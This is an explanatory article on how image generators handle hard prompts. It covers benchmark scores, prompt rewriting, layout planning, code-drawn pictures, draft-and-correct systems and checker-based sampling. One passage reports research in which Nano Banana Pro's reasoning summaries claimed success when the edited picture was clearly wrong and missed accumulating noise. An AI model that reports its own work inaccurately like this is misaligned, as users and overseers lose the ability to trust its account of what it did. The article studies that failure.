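| Text fidelity | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 41.5 | 30.4 |
| Symbolic systems (circuits, sheet music) | 45.5 | 42.3 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 20.5 |
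| Long-range consistency | 30.0 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 38.4 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 23.0 |
| World knowledge | 27.5 | 26.0 | 17.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Overall, strict | 40.5 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 14.9 |
| Overall, relaxed | 56.1 | 52.4 | 48.9 | 40.0 | 29.6 |

The researchers selected the prompts for difficulty, so GPT-Image-2.5's strict score of 14.9 doesn't mean that it fails 85% of ordinary requests. Five other generators attempted each candidate task, and the researchers kept it only if fewer than three of them earned full marks and the average score was either below 35 or below 60 with at least one zero. They also told the AI agent proposing tasks to avoid kinds that GPT-Image-2 could already do. One example to avoid was a still life that GPT-Image-2 had drawn correctly, with eight spatial relations such as a red cup to the left of a blue book. An example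 to imitate asked for exactly 37 red sweets scattered on a table, which GPT-Image-2 and Seedream had both got wrong.

Suppose that 90% of a user's requests are easy and a model gets 99% of them right, but it gets only 15% of the remaining, hard requests right. The user would be satisfied 91% of the time, while a test containing only the hard requests would give a score of 15%. The selection may also have lowered the scores of the five generators used in it. Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 were not among them, so their leads over those five may be slightly exaggerated.

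### Rewriting the prompt

A language model that rewrites a prompt can do the reasoning before the generator starts. For the 23 dice, it can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives add up to 131 and ask for those. Even if the new prompt is correct, the generator still has to draw 23 dice with the right faces.

The results in *GenOlympiad* fit this division of labour. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's overall strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, was in latent computation, where the difficulty is often working out what to draw. The score for quantity and precision rose only from 13.2 to 24.3. A second run without rewriting scored 14.2 overall, so the overall gain is too large to be chance. The gain came even though the researchers had tried to avoid tasks that a language model could solve by computing the answer and describing it.

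Spatial reasoning was the exception, falling from 18.4 to 12.5. The relaxed score hardly changed, from 34.6 to 34.3, so the fall may be partly chance. Three-dimensional scenes are also hard to describe precisely in words. The choice of rewriter matters too. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to rewrite prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

Rewriting a prompt can also introduce an error. Conwell and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rewrote negated prompts for DALL·E 3, it usually kept the unwanted object in the text. A safe rewriter would have to check the new prompt against every constraint in the original.

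### Planning a layout

A layout can specify a count and positions in numbers instead of words. Lian, Li and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this approach in *LLM-grounded Diffusion*. They gave a language model instructions and a few examples, and had it turn each prompt into a list of captioned boxes with coordinates. A request for four apples had to produce four boxes, each captioned "an apple". The language model also wrote a background description and moved anything the user wanted to exclude into a negative prompt.

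Stable Diffusion then drew one object for each box and combined the unfinished objects during the early steps, much as Stitch later did. To keep each object in its box, the program strengthened the attention between the object's name and the area inside the box, and weakened the attention between the name and the area outside it.

Lian and colleagues tested the plan and the picture separately on 400 simple prompts, with an object detector checking the pictures. GPT-3.5 wrote the layouts and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the pictures:

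| Type of prompt (2023) | Correct layouts (%) | Correct pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100 | 100 |
| Counts | 97 | 62 |
| Attributes of objects | 100 | 65 |
| Positions | 99 | 79 |
| Average | 99 | 77 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 37% without the layouts, so they helped a great deal. Nearly all the remaining errors arose in the drawing stage, after the planning. Adding a component trained to follow boxes confirmed this by raising accuracy on counts from 62% to 86% with the same language model. The perfect score on negation comes from the negative prompt, which is much less reliable for harder requests such as a bicycle without wheels.

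A layout can also be correct but ambiguous. For a table with apples on it, the language model placed the boxes as if the viewer were looking down from above. The boxes did not specify a camera angle, and Stable Diffusion drew the table from the side, so the apples were not on it. When then asked for a side view and correct object sizes, the language model changed the boxes, and Stable Diffusion drew the picture correctly.

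### Drawing with code

A program can set exact shapes, colours and angles as well as positions. A loop that runs 37 times draws 37 discs. For a clock at 2:35, the program can turn the minute hand 35 × 6 = 210° from the top and the hour hand (2 + 35/60) × 30 = 77.5°. Unlike an image model, it has no tendency to draw 10:10, and it needs no reference image.

The guarantee covers only what the program specifies, and the language model can write the wrong program. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 on quantity and precision, compared with 17.1 for Nano Banana Pro and 13.2 for GPT-Image-2.5, but it still failed about three tasks in five. This category covers ratios, angles and instrument readings as well as counts, and the objects also have to be recognisable.

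Code's advantage in *GenOlympiad* seems to come mostly from the language model's reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5 when it wrote code and 33.0 when it only rewrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. Rewriting therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-Image-2.5 alone and GPT-5.6 Sol's code. Code added most in spatial reasoning (28.2 against 12.5) and symbolic systems (42.3 against 30.4), where exact coordinates matter. The comparison is approximate because the language models could search the web when they wrote code, which may have helped with factual prompts.

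The coding models' pictures look worse than those of some image generators. GPT-4.1 rated visual quality from 0 to 10, giving GPT-Image-2.5 an average of 5.51, Nano Banana Pro 5.08 and each of the two coding models 4.61. Seedream 5.0 Pro, an ordinary image generator, got 4.62, so the loss in quality is modest by this measure.

Direct comparisons show a larger loss for some subjects. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) gave 200 prompts from existing benchmarks to GPT-6 Astra and let it draw with JavaScript. A judge model preferred Astra's output to GPT-Image-1's for 92% of designs and diagrams, but for only 13% of scenes and 6% of pictures of people and other living things. The coded pictures did especially badly on anatomy, lighting and materials. GPT-Image-1 dates from 2025, so the gap to current generators is probably wider.

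On ordinary prompts, code is not clearly more accurate than a strong image generator. GPT-6 Astra's pictures met 85.8% of the requirements in Zhou and colleagues' checklists, compared with 90.7% for GPT-Image-2 and 68.8% for GPT-Image-1. For designs and diagrams, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Image-2 scored almost the same, at 94.6% and 94.4%. It is reasonable to ask for code when a chart or clock face must be exact, but probably not for a portrait.

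Some systems try to combine the precision of code with the appearance of a generated picture. In *CoCo* (2026), a model writes a program, runs it to produce a plain draft, and redraws the draft more realistically. *GenClaw* (2026) describes a similar process in which an existing generator, such as Qwen-Image or Nano Banana, produces the final picture. The program can guarantee 12 cups in the draft, but the generator can still merge two of them when it adds texture and light, so these systems need to check the final picture as well as the code.

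### When a model checks its own picture

Checking helps enforce a request only if the checker notices the error and the generator can correct it. *Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of both kinds in Nano Banana Pro, which reasons before and after it draws. Google provides only a summary of this reasoning, and the final parts of the summary compare the picture with the request.

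In an April 2026 experiment, Tang and colleagues asked the model to add an apple to a picture of a table, then repeated the request on each resulting picture for 100 steps. In one run, the count stayed at seven for three steps in a row. Each time, the summary correctly listed seven apples before the edit but wrongly listed eight after it. At the next step, the model added a whole row. In another experiment, the model sometimes replaced a fruit when it should have added one.

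In rare cases the model noticed a mismatch and redrew the picture. More often, it reported success in its summary even when the picture was clearly wrong. Tang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the full reasoning may contain doubts that the summary leaves out. Still, the apple example shows that a model can count the objects in the old picture correctly and work out the right target, yet fail to check the new picture correctly.

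Repeated correction also damages the picture. When the researchers repeatedly asked Nano Banana Pro to copy an image exactly, obvious noise appeared after 5 to 10 steps. The model's summaries did not mention the noise until much later, after an average of 20 steps for one image and 37 for another. Of the 23 separate image-quality programs tested, 21 gave some degraded pictures better scores than the cleaner versions. A system that corrects pictures by editing them should therefore limit the number of edits or return to an earlier version.

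### Draft and correct

*DraCo* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds checking into image generation, using Bagel, an open-weight model that can interpret and generate images. Bagel generates a small draft, compares it with the prompt and writes a correction. It then generates a larger image from the draft, the prompt and the correction. In one example, the draft contained nine apples instead of seven, and the correction was to remove the top one and the one at the bottom left.

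Bagel could not do this without further training. Even when given a correct list of changes, it often failed to make them or drew an entirely new picture. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained it on about 240,000 examples of drafts and corrections. Its overall GenEval score rose from 78% to 86%. The score for two objects with different colours rose from 63% to 76%, and the position score from 64% to 70%.

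Counting stayed at 81%. On the harder benchmark GenEval++, the score for plain counting prompts fell from 60% to 53%, although the overall score rose from 37% to 40%. The results don't show whether Bagel overlooked the wrong counts or failed to correct them. The extra training may also explain some of the gains in colour and position.

A system can make corrections more exact by giving some of them to a program. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, did this in RISE-Agent, which edits existing pictures:

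1. GPT-5.1 works out what the result should look like. It can search the web or use small programs, for example to solve a Sudoku or find the shortest path through a grid.
2. Either the image editor FLUX.2 Klein 9B or a set of 12 exact drawing tools makes the change. The tools can add a line or replace a label without altering any other pixel.
3. Gemini 3 Flash accepts the result, requests a local correction or sends the task back for a new plan. The system allows at most two corrections and one new plan.

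RISE-Agent completed 48.0% of 1,000 editing tasks, compared with 12.9% for FLUX.2 Klein 9B alone and 56.6% for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the best system tested. On logic tasks such as mazes and puzzles, RISE-Agent scored 39.0%, compared with 0.5% for FLUX.2 Klein 9B and 27.0% for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. Exact tools suit such tasks because one misplaced line can make a solution wrong.

These scores probably overstate RISE-Agent's ability somewhat. The system could correct or reject pictures using Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that later graded them on two of the benchmark's three criteria. When Yang and colleagues tested the system with Chinese instructions, its score on logic tasks fell to 25.0%.

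### Choosing from several pictures

The simplest way to use a checker is to generate several pictures and keep one that passes. If each picture satisfies all five constraints 59% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one correct picture 97% of the time (1 − 0.41⁴). A perfect checker would therefore raise the success rate to 97%, while one that can't distinguish correct pictures from wrong ones would leave it at 59%, because it would be choosing at random.

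Most checkers fall between these extremes. Let p be the share of generated pictures that are correct, t the share of correct pictures that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong pictures that it accepts. If the system keeps drawing until the checker accepts a picture, then

probability that the accepted picture is correct = p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

In the validation of *GenOlympiad* on 117 hard questions, the judge model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when it first marked the evidence on the picture. Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time and the judge is equally likely to err on correct and wrong pictures. When answering directly, the judge would accept 68.4% of correct pictures and 31.6% of wrong ones, so only 19% of the pictures it accepted would be correct. If it marked the evidence first, 54% of accepted pictures would be correct.

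The weaker checker also stops sooner, after about three pictures on average instead of about six, because it accepts so many wrong ones. Careful checking also takes a lot of computation. *GenOlympiad*'s scoring makes an average of 59.5 calls to the judge model for each picture.

More attempts can't raise either figure, because the process ends as soon as the checker accepts a picture. A checker with a learned default can do even worse, because it may reject every correct picture of a five-legged dog. Sampling also works only if the generator sometimes produces a correct picture. In Yue and Vance's test, Flux.1 Dev produced no correct pictures of large groups, so even a perfect checker would have had none to accept.
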